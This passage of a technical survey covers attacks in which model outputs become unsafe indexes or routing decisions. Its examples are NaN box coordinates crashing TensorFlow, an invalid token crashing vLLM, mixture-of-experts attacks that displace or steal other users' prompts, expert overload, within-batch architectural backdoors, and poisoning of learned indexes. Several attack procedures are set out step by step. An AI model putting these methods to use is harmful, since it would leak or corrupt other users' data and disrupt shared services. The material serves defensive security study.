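The two versions do the same thing for every ordinary number and for both infinities. They differ for NaN because any comparison of NaN with `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=` is false. In version A, "NaN < 0" and "NaN ≥ n" are both false, so the program doesn't reject the value and goes on to use it. Version B rejects it because "NaN ≥ 0" is false.

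A reviewer who thinks in ordinary logic will see A and B as the same check, and someone tidying the code may well replace B with A. The compiler can also undo the protection. GCC and Clang, two common C and C++ compilers, have an option, `-ffast-math`, that speeds up numerical code partly by assuming that NaN never occurs. Under that assumption the two versions are equivalent, so the compiler may turn one into the other. It may also delete an explicit test for NaN.

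Forcing a value into range can fail in the same way as version A. A function that sets `x` to 0 if `x < 0` and to 639 if `x > 639` returns NaN unchanged, because neither condition holds.

Version B has its own, smaller gap if the program rounds to the nearest whole number instead of down. With `n` = 640, the value 639.7 passes the check and then rounds to 640, one position past the end.

### Very large boxes in TensorFlow

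A flaw in `tf.image.crop_and_resize`, a function in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, is an example of a NaN in box coordinates reaching a memory access. The function takes pictures and a list of boxes, cuts out each box and scales the pieces to one size. Each box is stored as four 32-bit floating-point numbers. According to TensorFlow's *crop and resize* documentation, the function multiplies a vertical coordinate by the picture's height minus one, as in the example above. This is the first step in computing an address.

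*CVE-2020-15266 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that in versions before 2.4.0, the CPU code received very large values in the `boxes` argument as NaN. Operating on the NaN was undefined behaviour and later produced a segmentation fault. The GitHub advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-XWHF-G6J5-J5GC* (2020) reproduces, is titled "Float cast overflow undefined behavior" (a cast is a conversion between types). That title points to step 3, and the segmentation fault is what one would expect from the x86 row of the table.

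A number too large for 32-bit floating point becomes infinity, not NaN, and both versions of the range check would reject infinity. Something presumably turned the infinity into NaN before the check, but the descriptions omit this step. Ordinary cropping arithmetic can do this in several ways. If a picture is one pixel high, the scaling step multiplies infinity by zero, which gives NaN. If a box's top and bottom edges are both infinite, subtracting one from the other to get the height also gives NaN.

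In the published descriptions of CVE-2020-15266, the large value is an argument to a library function, which any caller can type by hand. None of them attributes the value to a model. The CVE is therefore good evidence that the sink was dangerous, but it does not show that a detector has ever produced the value or that an attacker has made one do so.

A model output could plausibly reach `crop_and_resize` as a box, however, because some object detectors work in two stages. The first network proposes regions that may contain an object. The program then cuts each region out of the picture, or out of a grid of intermediate values computed from it, and scales the pieces to a common size so that a second network can classify them. `crop_and_resize` cuts and scales in one call, so it is a natural choice here, and the boxes it receives are then outputs of the first network.

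In detectors that calculate a box's height as the exponential of a raw output, an output of about 89 makes the height infinite in 32-bit arithmetic, since $e^{89}$ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸. If the program then places the edges half a height above and below the centre, the top edge is minus infinity and the bottom edge is plus infinity. To pick the pixels for the crop, a program would typically start at the top edge and add multiples of a spacing that is also infinite, which produces NaN. A raw output of 89 would be extraordinary for a normal photograph. Limiting boxes to the picture before cropping would also replace the infinite edges with finite ones, so the NaN can arise this way only if neither the detector nor the surrounding program does so.

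The severity ratings reflect this dependence on the surrounding program. GitHub rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, on the grounds that an attack is complex and would disrupt the service only a little. That rating is listed in *GHSA-xwhf-g6j5-j5gc* (2020), a record in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. Another OSV record for the same flaw, *CVE-2020-15266* (2020), describes the attack as easy to carry out over a network and the loss of availability as severe. Arch Linux's *CVE-2020-15266 log* lists the severity as low and the flaw as not remotely exploitable. Each of these ratings can be reasonable for some program. A crash in a researcher's own script wastes a few minutes, but a public service that passes unchecked boxes to the function could lose its server process.

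Two other TensorFlow flaws also involve bad indexes, but the indexes come from a different source. CVE-2021-37687 concerns the gather operations in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices. A gather operation reads the elements at a given list of positions. The code didn't check for negative positions, so an attacker could put them in a model file and read data from elsewhere in the program's memory. CVE-2022-35939 concerns the reverse operation, scatter, which writes values to listed positions. A position below zero or beyond the end made the program write in the wrong place or crash.

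In the gather case, the index is part of the model file, and in the scatter case it is an argument to the operation. No learned function has to compute either index, so an attacker who controls the file or the argument can set the index directly instead of searching for an input that produces it. If a developer used a network's output as the list of positions, the same operations would become sinks for model outputs, and the missing bounds check would be equally dangerous, though harder to exploit.

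### Token numbers as indexes

Language model servers routinely use model outputs as array indexes. A model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has an embedding table with one row of numbers for each token. To process a token, the server looks up its row. After selecting the next token, the server feeds that token's number back in as an index into the same table.

This is normally safe, because the selection step can only pick a number from 0 to 151,935. But servers now run a lot of extra code around that step to speed up generation. In July 2026, a flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, showed how this code can produce a token number that doesn't exist.

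The flaw involves speculative decoding, in which a small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and a large "target" model scores all the guesses in one pass. Scoring several tokens in a row takes the large model about as long as scoring one, because much of the time goes on moving its weights through the processor. If the guesses are good, the server gets several tokens from a single pass of the target model.

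The draft model's guesses must not change what users receive, so the server uses rejection sampling to decide which to keep. Let $p(t)$ be the target model's probability for token $t$ and $q(t)$ the draft model's. The server accepts a guess $t$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)$$

If it rejects the guess, it discards the guesses after it and draws a replacement from the probability that the draft model had left uncovered:

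$$r(t) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(t) - q(t))}{\sum_s \max(0,\; p(s) - q(s))}$$

Suppose the target model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draft model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft model proposes A too often, so the server accepts A only five times in seven, which reduces its share from 0.7 to 0.5. The server always accepts B and C. Rejected proposals make up 0.2 of the total, which the server splits evenly between B and C because each is 0.1 short. The final shares match the target model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

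In general, the server outputs $t$ as an accepted guess with probability $\min(p(t), q(t))$ and as a replacement with probability $\max(0, p(t) - q(t))$. These probabilities always add up to $p(t)$.

The vLLM documentation uses the term "accepted token" for a guess that passes the test and "recovered token" for a replacement. If every guess passes, the server uses the target model's scores to add one more token, called a "bonus token". The July flaw was in the code for recovered tokens.

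### How token 151,936 crashed a server

OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026) traces the failure on a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. According to the advisory, the failure starts when several users' requests overlap and some are cancelled partway while speculative decoding is running. The requests use ordinary options, such as forcing the reply into a fixed format, banning certain words or setting a minimum length.

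The sampler rejects a guess and produces a recovered token numbered 151,936, one more than the last valid token number. It writes this number in the first position of the request's row of results, followed by several entries of −1, which are padding for empty positions.

The next step prepares the token that the draft model will continue from. It takes the number in the first position as the request's real next token and converts it to −1. The server then copies this −1 into the draft model's input:

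```
sampler's result        151936, -1, -1, ...
next token              -1
draft model's input     -1, 0, 0, 0, ...
```

When the model later uses −1 to look up a row, no such row exists, so a check in the code on the graphics processor (GPU) fails and halts the work. The error often appears further on, in the attention calculation that relates tokens to one another, and exactly where it appears depends on timing.

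A single worker process runs the model for all users, so the crash ends every request in progress. No later request can finish until someone restarts the worker. The reporter's test script used only the server's public Generate and Abort calls, and it sent another request after the crash to confirm that it failed too. An attacker could keep the service down by repeating the sequence.

NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* lists every version before 0.24.0 as affected. OSV starts the range at 0.17.1, the only version on which the reporter confirmed the crash. The severity score is 7.5 out of 10, based entirely on loss of availability. In the public record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that a proof of concept exists and that attackers could automate the attack. The descriptions report no leaked memory or code execution. The check on the GPU turned a possible out-of-bounds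 read into a crash.

### The model's numbers or the server's bookkeeping

Most of the fault is in the server's state handling. The model has no score for token 151,936, so the selection code must have produced that number. OSV describes the flaw as a state-handling bug in speculative decoding and rules out invalid token numbers in the requests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* page misleadingly calls the requests "malformed", but each request is valid and their combination causes the problem.

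vLLM already filters the sampler's results when it prepares them for users, discarding every −1 and every number at least the size of the vocabulary. This filter would have removed 151,936 from a reply, but it does not cover the separate route by which the draft model receives its next token.

On that other route, the preparation step replaces the invalid number with −1, which is equally invalid as an index. Using −1 to mark a missing value is common and works well as long as every later step handles it. In the same source file, the code that looks up the probabilities of chosen tokens first replaces each −1 with 0, and a comment says this avoids an error. The draft model's input had no such replacement.

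The advisory doesn't explain why the sampler produced 151,936, but an older version of the code, in vLLM's *rejection sampler* documentation, suggests one possible answer. To draw a recovered token, this version divides each token's leftover probability by a random positive number and takes the position of the largest result. The random numbers follow an exponential distribution, so each token is chosen with the correct probability. GPU code of this kind works on arrays whose length is a power of two, so the server pads the 151,936 positions to 262,144, and the first padding position, counting from zero, is number 151,936.

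Normally the sampler can't select a padding position, because padding results are zero, no real token's result is below zero, and ties go to the real tokens. If all the real results were NaN and the search for the largest value skipped them, the sampler would select the first padding position and return the exact number in the advisory.

NaN could arise here even if the model's scores were valid. The server forbids a token by setting its score to minus infinity. If several options together forbade every token, the probability calculation would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity and return NaN for every token. The older code's acceptance test has the form of version B, so it would treat NaN as a rejection. The server would then have to draw a recovered token from the same NaN values.

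This explanation is a guess. It fits the number 151,936 and the options in the reporter's requests, but vLLM has since rewritten the sampling code, and a mix-up between overlapping requests could also be the cause. If the guess is right, the attacker gets the bad number by choosing conflicting options and hardly needs to influence the model.

CVE-2026-54234 shows that remote users of a real server could cause an invalid token number, and that one such number was enough to stop the service for everyone. It is not a case of an attacker steering a model's scores towards a chosen value. It is closer to the subject than the TensorFlow flaw in one respect, because the bad index came from the step that turns model outputs into tokens, while the server was handling ordinary requests.

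MITRE's record lists CWE-20 (improper input validation) and CWE-1284 (improper validation of a specified quantity in input). Both labels suggest that the server should have checked the requests more carefully, but this would not have helped much because the requests were individually valid. CWE-129, which covers unchecked array indexes, would describe the last step better.

An earlier vLLM crash involved the same machinery but no invalid token. OSV's *GHSA-83vm-p52w-f9pw* (2026), published in May, attributes it to an array of the wrong shape. Versions 0.18.0 to 0.19.1 offered a speculative method called `extract_hidden_states`. From the second step onwards, the sampler returned two columns per request, one for the guess and one for a possible bonus token, but later code expected one. While changing another part of the code, a developer had removed a line that arranged the result correctly.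 Any request with a penalty for repeated words then made the server combine arrays of different widths, which crashed the whole engine.

A single request could cause that crash, with no particular timing. Version 0.20.0 fixes it by keeping only the first column, and operators who could not upgrade could remove the penalty settings from incoming requests. A similar filter is hard to design for the recovered-token flaw because no single setting triggers it. Red Hat advises anyone unable to upgrade to let only trusted clients reach the Generate and Abort calls, which is of little use to a company that serves the general public.

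## Outputs that assign requests to shared buffers

Language-model servers process tokens from many users in one batch because GPUs work most efficiently on many tokens at once. In some models, a small learned component assigns each token to a destination. Space at each destination may be limited, so one user's tokens can take up space that another user's tokens need.

### How a router assigns tokens

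A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This allows a very large model to run with as little computation as a smaller one.

A small learned model called the router scores every expert for each token, and the server runs the *k* experts with the highest scores. If $z$ is the token's list of numbers, the layer computes, in simplified form,

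$$z' = z + \sum_{i \in K(z)} g_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

where $e_i(z)$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i(z)$ is its score and $K(z)$ is the set of *k* selected experts. The separate $z$ at the front is the residual connection, which carries the token's old values past the experts.

Training usually encourages the router to spread tokens evenly, but some experts still get far more than others. To keep memory use predictable, a program can give each expert a buffer with a fixed number of slots, known as its capacity:

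$$\text{capacity} = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{k \times C \times \text{tokens in the batch}}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts and $C$ is the capacity factor. When $C = 1$, there are just enough slots if the tokens are spread evenly. If a token's expert is full, the program either sends the token to another expert or drops it. Dropping the token removes that expert's term from the sum. If $k = 1$, the sum is then empty and the token leaves the layer unchanged.

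For example, with a batch of 8 tokens, 4 experts, *k* = 1 and $C$ = 1, each expert has 2 slots. The first four tokens, a1 to a4, belong to one user, and the last four, v1 to v4, belong to another. The server fills the slots in batch order.

| Expert | Slots when the first user is ordinary | Slots when the first user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, v2 | v2, empty |
| 2 | v1, v3 | a1, a2 |
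| 3 | a2, v4 | v4, empty |
| 4 | a3, a4 | a3, a4 |

The attacker has chosen words for a1 and a2 that the router sends to expert 2. By the time the server reaches v1 and v3, expert 2 is full, so the server drops both, even though experts 1 and 3 have free slots. The second user's request is the same in both cases, but the answer may differ.

### Filling an expert's buffer

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that this can change a model's answer. The program stays within the buffer's limit by leaving tokens out, so the attack does not corrupt memory, even though the title uses a term from memory safety.

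They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and *k* = 2. It uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. Mixtral is not vulnerable by default because it sets no capacity limit, so they added one. The victim's prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", which is 12 tokens long. Seven attacker prompts of the same length brought the batch to 96 tokens, and each expert had 38 slots, a capacity factor of about 1.6.

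The attacker used a random search that replaced five tokens in every attacker prompt each round and kept the change if it narrowed the gap between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. At the start, 37 attacker tokens and one victim token filled the second expert's buffer, so one more attacker token ahead of the victim's was enough to push the victim's token out. This happened at round 60, and "1" replaced "2" as the most likely answer. Initially, "2" had led by only about 26% to 20%.

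The attacker did not need the model's weights but had to control the other seven prompts, keep them in the same batch as the victim's and put the victim's last. The search also relied on the model's scores for the victim's prompt, which a real attacker would normally see only by submitting a copy of a prompt they expected someone else to send. Hayes and colleagues tried the finished batch on two similar sums to see whether the attack could work on other prompts. One answer became wrong, and the other stayed right with a slightly lower probability.

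In a second experiment, the attacker tried to keep the victim's tokens out of one expert. Each expert had 20 slots. The targeted expert initially processed six of the victim's twelve tokens, and within 28 rounds it processed none. This version requires access to the model's internals because the attacker has to watch the expert's buffer.

Several changes stopped the original attack:

- **No capacity limit**, or a limit as large as the whole batch. This removes the weakness completely, but at some cost in memory and computation.
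- **A larger capacity factor.** The attack worked at 0.8 and 1.6 and failed at 2 and above.
- **Random batch order.** The attack failed when the victim came first. Being first is not complete protection when *k* = 2, because the server assigns everyone's first-choice experts before anyone's second choices.
- **Random choice of experts**, weighted by the router's scores, so that the attacker can't be sure which expert to fill.

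Hayes and colleagues say the last three offer no guarantee. They also suggest running sensitive requests twice, with different batch orders, and investigating any large difference between the answers. They describe the work as a "proof-of-concept" in a "toy experimental setting" and say it is unclear whether such attacks threaten deployed models.

The capacity formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a larger batch an attacker must supply. To fill one expert with only their own tokens, an attacker needs a share $kC/n$ of the batch's tokens, which is 40% in the Mixtral test. For a model with 128 experts and *k* = 8, the share would be only 10% at the same capacity factor, but a victim's token that lost one expert would still have seven others.

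### Reading another user's prompt through a tie

Dropped tokens can also reveal what another user wrote. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on expert-choice routing. In this scheme, the server ranks all the tokens in the batch for each expert and keeps the top $K$, whereas routing usually selects the best experts for each token. Some tokens may therefore get no expert.

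Suppose an expert has one slot left after the attacker has filled the others with high-scoring tokens. The victim's next unknown token scores 0.80 for this expert. The attacker submits a guess at that token, preceded by the part of the victim's message that the attacker already knows. A wrong guess that scores 0.85 takes the slot, and one that scores 0.75 loses it, whatever the order of the two tokens in the batch. If the guess is right, both tokens have the same text before them and get the same score, so the one that comes first in the batch takes the slot. Swapping the order therefore changes the attacker's own output only when the guess is right.

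The full attack recovers a message one token at a time:

1. Guess the next token and its rank in one expert's list.
2. Build a batch with the known text plus the guess, "blocking" prompts that fill all but one of the slots ranked above it, and a long padding prompt that increases the capacity.
3. Send the batch twice, once with the guess before the victim's message and once after it.
4. Use a local copy of the model to work out from the two outputs whether the expert processed the guessed token.
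5. If it did so only when the guess came first, add the token to the known text. Otherwise, try another rank or token.

The padding also makes the list longer than 32 entries, because the sorting code in the attacked version of PyTorch kept tied values in their original order on a GPU only above that length. Step 4 is necessary because rounding differences or the rest of the victim's message can also change the output.

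Yona and colleagues tested the attack on only the first two layers of Mixtral, which they had switched to expert-choice routing. They rounded internal values to five digits to produce ties. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled letter by letter, so the attacker had only 27 characters to try. The attack recovered 996 words in full and 4,833 of 4,838 characters. It needed up to about 100 queries to the target model per character on average. An attacker who already has a guess at the entire message can confirm it with two queries.

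The number of queries grows with $VM^2$, where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $M$ is the length of the message. By simple scaling, trying Mixtral's real vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in order would take over 100,000 queries per token. A language model that proposed likely guesses could greatly reduce this. The local computation is a bigger obstacle, because a token may or may not reach each of $N$ experts in each of $D$ layers, which gives $2^{DN}$ possible paths. Two layers of eight experts have 65,536 paths, while Mixtral's full 32 layers have $2^{256}$.

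The attacker must also know the model's weights, control the order of the batch and repeatedly have the victim's message processed alongside their own. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems, but they expect others could improve it, perhaps by targeting the last layer, where there are no later paths to trace. As defences, they propose keeping different users' data independent within a batch, or adding randomness to the capacity, the batch order, the input or the routing. Randomness alone seems weaker, since an attacker who can repeat a query might average it out.

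### Routing in models of 2025 and 2026

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* that most current language models use token-choice routing, the scheme in the first formula. The router scores each token from that token's own numbers, so other requests can affect which experts process it only through a capacity limit.

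Such limits appear to be uncommon when models answer users. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing models often run "dropless", meaning without a limit. Training practice is more mixed. The training library Megatron Core processes every token by default and offers dropping as an option (*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026). The developers of Mellum2 trained it without a limit, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says each step initially took about 15% longer than with a capacity factor of 1.5. *CIPHER-MoE* (October 2026) still uses limits in training and found that dropping tokens gave better results than rerouting them. A limit used in training exposes users only if the server keeps it when the model answers them.

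DeepSeek-V4 also selects experts by scoring each token, except in its first few expert layers, where a fixed function of the token's ID selects them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes GPU code that gives a token exactly the same output regardless of its position in the batch. Dropping tokens in batch order would break that property. The code also prevents the GPU from splitting a sum differently depending on the batch, which would change the last digits of the result.

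Expert-choice routing doesn't suit models that write text from left to right, because it ranks all the tokens in a message and the later ones don't exist yet. The method is returning in diffusion language models, which refine many positions at once. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports faster decoding and better accuracy after replacing only the router in existing models. When such a model handles one request at a time, all the competing tokens belong to the same user. If a server ranked several users' tokens together, each user's routing would depend on the other users' tokens, which is the dependence that Yona and colleagues exploited.

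Therefore, neither 2024 attack works against a token-choice model without a capacity limit. Outsiders usually can't check which settings a closed commercial service uses.

### Overloading experts without a limit

Removing the limit leaves servers open to a different attack. Large models spread their experts over several GPUs, and all the GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next. If most tokens go to experts on one GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it.

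Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, cause this with a prompt that repeats a single token thousands of times. The copies have nearly identical internal values, so the router sends almost all of them to the same few experts. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. If there are $M$ GPUs with $E_d$ experts each, the busiest GPU can receive at most

$$\frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k/M}$$

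times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, with one expert on each, this is 1/(2/8) = 4.

On eight GPUs, batches made up entirely of attack prompts raised the time before a reply begins by 20% to 148% across 13 models. Such batches harm other users by making them queue. When half the batch came from ordinary users, the increase was 7% to 65%. For one Qwen3 model on 32 GPUs, the formula allows a slowdown of up to 16 times, but the expert computation took only about three times as long. The attacker can't choose which experts the repeated token reaches, and those experts may sit on different GPUs.

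Huang and colleagues also sent attack prompts to commercial services at a low rate. Depending on the model, replies to these prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to begin as replies to normal prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, they took at least 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the local test on eight GPUs. The slowdown may be larger because the providers use more GPUs, or because something besides routing slows these prompts down. Operators can place the most easily overloaded experts on separate GPUs, but in simulations this did not help models that use one expert per token.

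Capacity limits would stop this overload, and He and colleagues propose bringing them back to improve performance rather than security. In OLMoE, they found experts with more than seven times the average load. With a capacity factor of 1.5, dropping the last tokens to arrive reduced an average benchmark score from 64.0 to 55.1, while dropping those with the lowest router scores reduced it only to 63.1. Dropping by score also gives the same result in any batch order, so an attacker can't benefit from being first, but can still displace a victim's token with tokens that score higher for the same expert. Whether a token is kept also depends on the other tokens in the batch, much as in expert-choice routing, so a tie might leak information here too.

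The threshold routing proposed by Sun and colleagues avoids this dependence. Training produces a fixed cutoff for each expert, and a token goes to every expert for which its score exceeds the cutoff, regardless of the other tokens' scores. Loads are even on average. A model with 2.4 billion parameters that used this method matched the quality of token-choice routing after training on 1.6 times fewer tokens. Sun and colleagues added a capacity setting in their experiments to avoid running out of GPU memory, and a server that enforced such a limit across users would restore the dependence. A fixed cutoff also doesn't prevent a repeated token from overloading the experts it reaches.

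### Other leaks between requests

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who can alter a model's structure can receive or replace another user's reply without relying on a router. The attack adds a few operations to the model that copy data between positions in the batch when a trigger phrase appears. A third party could add these operations while converting a model to another file format, then republish it.

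The Batch Isolation Checker is a defence that examines a model's operations before anyone uses the model. It numbers the users in each batch and, for every value in the computation, tracks the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have affected that value. If the two numbers differ for any output, the model may be mixing users' data.

The checker proved 361 of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face free of such mixing and found it in 269. The cause in those 269 was an ordinary operation, not a planted backdoor. The operation converts values to 8-bit integers using the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so one user's extreme value changes the rounding for everyone. Küchler and colleagues think this may be hard to exploit. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, and the tool can't handle models in which the size of an array depends on the data.

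The checker also ignores timing, which can reveal which experts processed a user's request to an attacker on the same machine. In one method from *MoEcho* (2025), the attacker forces all the experts out of memory, waits for the victim's model to produce a token and then times how long each expert takes to load. The ones that load quickly are those the victim just used. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating records of which experts a model selects as sensitive, because an attacker can use them to reconstruct the text. It does not extract these selections from timing measurements, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. Dropless routing does not protect against this kind of attack, because the attacker observes the victim's experts without competing for them.

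## Outputs that predict where data is stored

The cropping program uses a bad coordinate to access memory without checking it first. Some databases also use a model's output as a position in memory, but they check the record they find there and search nearby if it is the wrong one, so an attacker who spoils the prediction can usually only make the database slower or larger.

### How a learned index finds a record

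A database finds a record from its key, such as a customer number, by using an index, which is usually a B-tree. At each level of the tree, the program compares the wanted key with a few stored keys and follows a pointer to the next level. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, whatever the keys are.

A learned index replaces most of these comparisons with a calculation. Suppose the records lie in an array sorted by key. The position of key $k$, counting from 1, is then the number of keys up to and including $k$. Dividing this by the total number of keys $n$ gives the cumulative distribution function (CDF):

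$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of keys} \le k}{n}$$

A model that approximates $F$ can predict the position as $n F(k)$. For the keys 10, 20, …, 100, the position is exactly $k/10$, so a straight line can replace the tree.

Real keys seldom lie on one line, but short stretches of them often come close. The first design, the recursive model index (RMI), arranges its models in levels. The top model selects a model on the next level, usually a linear regression fitted to one stretch of keys, and that model predicts the key's position.

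The PGM-index fits straight line segments to the keys from left to right, extending each segment as long as every prediction stays within an error bound of $\varepsilon$ positions. ALEX, a third design, accepts new keys while running. It leaves gaps in its arrays for them and enlarges, splits or refits any part that fills up or becomes slow.

In all three designs, the prediction is the starting point for a local search. If $\varepsilon$ is 128, the record lies within a window of 257 positions, which a binary search covers in eight or nine comparisons. ALEX has no such bound, so it uses an exponential search, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and more positions away from the prediction until it has passed the key, then narrows the range.

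### Why the answers stay right

During the search, the program compares stored keys with the requested key, so a bad prediction makes the search longer but doesn't change which record it returns. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to distinguish "learned systems" from other software that contains a model. In a learned system, the model's accuracy affects speed or memory use but not the output.

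This protection depends on ordinary code being correct. A predicted position can lie outside the array, so the program must bring it back into range before reading. If the program searches only within a stored error bound, the bound must still hold after new keys are added, or the search may miss a record that exists. Some designs therefore include a proof of the bound.

### Five keys that spoil a perfect fit

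In the earlier example, a line exactly predicts the position of every key in 10, 20, …, 100. An attacker could insert 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the database builds its index. This is data poisoning, but the attacker has less freedom than usual because they choose only the keys, and the whole set determines the positions.

The new keys push every key from 20 upwards five places along, so the old line would be wrong by five positions for nine of the ten original keys. The database fits a new line $r = wk + b$ by least squares, where $r$ is the position:

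$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(k, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(k)}, \qquad b = \bar{r} - w\bar{k}$$

The mean key $\bar{k}$ is 41 and the mean position $\bar{r}$ is 8. The covariance is 1,900/15 and the variance 14,140/15, which gives $w$ ≈ 0.134 and $b$ ≈ 2.49.

| Key | True position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.83 | +2.83 |
| 11 (added) | 2 | 3.97 | +1.97 |
| 12 (added) | 3 | 4.10 | +1.10 |
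| 13 (added) | 4 | 4.24 | +0.24 |
| 14 (added) | 5 | 4.37 | −0.63 |
| 15 (added) | 6 | 4.51 | −1.49 |
| 20 | 7 | 5.18 | −1.82 |
| 30 | 8 | 6.52 | −1.48 |
| 40 | 9 | 7.87 | −1.13 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.21 | −0.79 |
| 60 | 11 | 10.55 | −0.45 |
| 70 | 12 | 11.90 | −0.10 |
| 80 | 13 | 13.24 | +0.24 |
| 90 | 14 | 14.58 | +0.58 |
| 100 | 15 | 15.93 | +0.93 |

The mean squared error has risen from 0 to 1.65, and the largest error is now 2.83 positions. An index that searches every position within its largest error previously checked one position and now checks up to six. A PGM-index with $\varepsilon$ = 1 would need two segments instead of one, the first ending at key 20 and the second running from 30 to 100.

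Most of this damage comes from where the attacker put the keys. If the attacker had added 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 instead, the largest error would have been only 0.29.

The last row shows why the program must check the range. The prediction for key 100 rounds to position 16, but the array has only 15 positions. A program that read position 16 before correcting the prediction would make an out-of-bounds access. The published attacks do not rely on this kind of mistake.

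### Choosing the keys to add

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first poisoning attack on learned indexes. The attacker knows all the existing keys and the model's parameters, and can add up to 20% more keys before the database builds the index. Every added key must lie between the smallest and largest existing keys, because an outlier would be easy to spot and remove.

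The attack tries only the unused numbers next to existing keys, because within any gap between two keys, the number that raises the model's error most is always at one end. Trying every unused number would take too long when keys range over billions of values. The attack adds the number that raises the error most, then repeats. Against an RMI, it also has to divide the added keys among the second-level models. It starts with equal shares and moves keys between neighbouring models for as long as the total error rises. It also limits how many keys it adds to each model, which makes detection harder.

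The damage, as a ratio of mean squared errors after and before poisoning, depended heavily on the data:

| Data and model | Largest increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| Evenly distributed keys, one linear regression | 100 times |
| Evenly distributed keys, whole RMI | 150 times |
| Log-normal keys (many small, a few very large), whole RMI | 300 times |
| Log-normal keys, worst single model in the RMI | 3,000 times |
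| 5,300 salaries of Miami-Dade County employees, whole RMI | 24 times |

The paper's abstract gives 3,000 for the whole RMI, but the results support only 300. The increases for a second real dataset, the latitudes of about 303,000 schools, were in the same range as those for the salaries.

These ratios make the attack look more harmful than it probably is. Because they are ratios of squared errors, a factor of 300 means that predictions are typically about 17 times as far off. A binary search needs only about four more comparisons to cover a range 17 times as wide. Kornaropoulos and colleagues could not measure lookup times because the fast code behind the original RMI was not public, so they measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. In the salary data, that distance tripled when they added 10% more keys.

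Kornaropoulos and colleagues discuss defences against poisoning but do not test any. One is TRIM, which discards the training points with the largest errors. They expect it to work badly on learned indexes because the added keys are close to legitimate ones in dense stretches, and because discarding a key changes the position of every later key. A more flexible model might resist poisoning better, but it would take more time and memory, and the reason for using a learned index is to save both.

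*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) assumes the same well-informed attacker and proves that the most harmful single key to add does always lie next to an existing one. It also shows that repeatedly adding the most harmful key does not always produce the most harmful set. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, that method adds 12 and then 10, but the most harmful pair is 37 and 38.

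The step-by-step attack usually causes nearly as much error as the most damaging choice of keys would. Sato and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error that any choice of keys could cause. In 3,000 test cases, this limit was on average only 3% above the error that the step-by-step attack achieved, and never more than 25% above it. A defender can calculate the limit for their own data to learn how bad the fit could become after a given number of insertions, which takes less time than running the attack.

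### Forcing more segments on the PGM-index

A PGM-index keeps every prediction within $\varepsilon$ positions, so poisoning cannot widen the final search. But it can force the index to use more segments, which take up memory and make it slower to find the right one. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui developed this attack, PGM-ATTACK, in a second paper, *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026).

The attack inserts runs of consecutive numbers next to legitimate keys. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 128 and a run of 257 inserted keys directly follows a legitimate key. The legitimate key and the last inserted key are 257 positions apart, so a flat line can't stay within 128 positions of both. A line steep enough to do so overshoots the next legitimate key, which is usually far away, so the segment has to end before that key. In general, $2\varepsilon + 1$ inserted keys are enough to cut a segment down to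 one legitimate key if the legitimate keys are sparse enough.

PGM-ATTACK moves through the data from left to right and adds between zero and $2\varepsilon + 1$ malicious keys to each segment. It is designed for an attacker who knows all the legitimate keys and $\varepsilon$, but it still has a substantial effect if the attacker guesses $\varepsilon$ wrongly. Preparing the malicious keys took between one and 15 hours for datasets of 200 to 800 million keys.

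With $\varepsilon$ = 128, adding 10% more keys raised the number of segments from 663 to 79,800 on YCSB, a benchmark dataset with nearly evenly spaced keys. This made the index 120 times as large. On the other real-world datasets, the index became 1.46 to 6.73 times as large. Adding the same number of randomly chosen keys doubled the index's size on YCSB and increased it by at most 2% on the other datasets.

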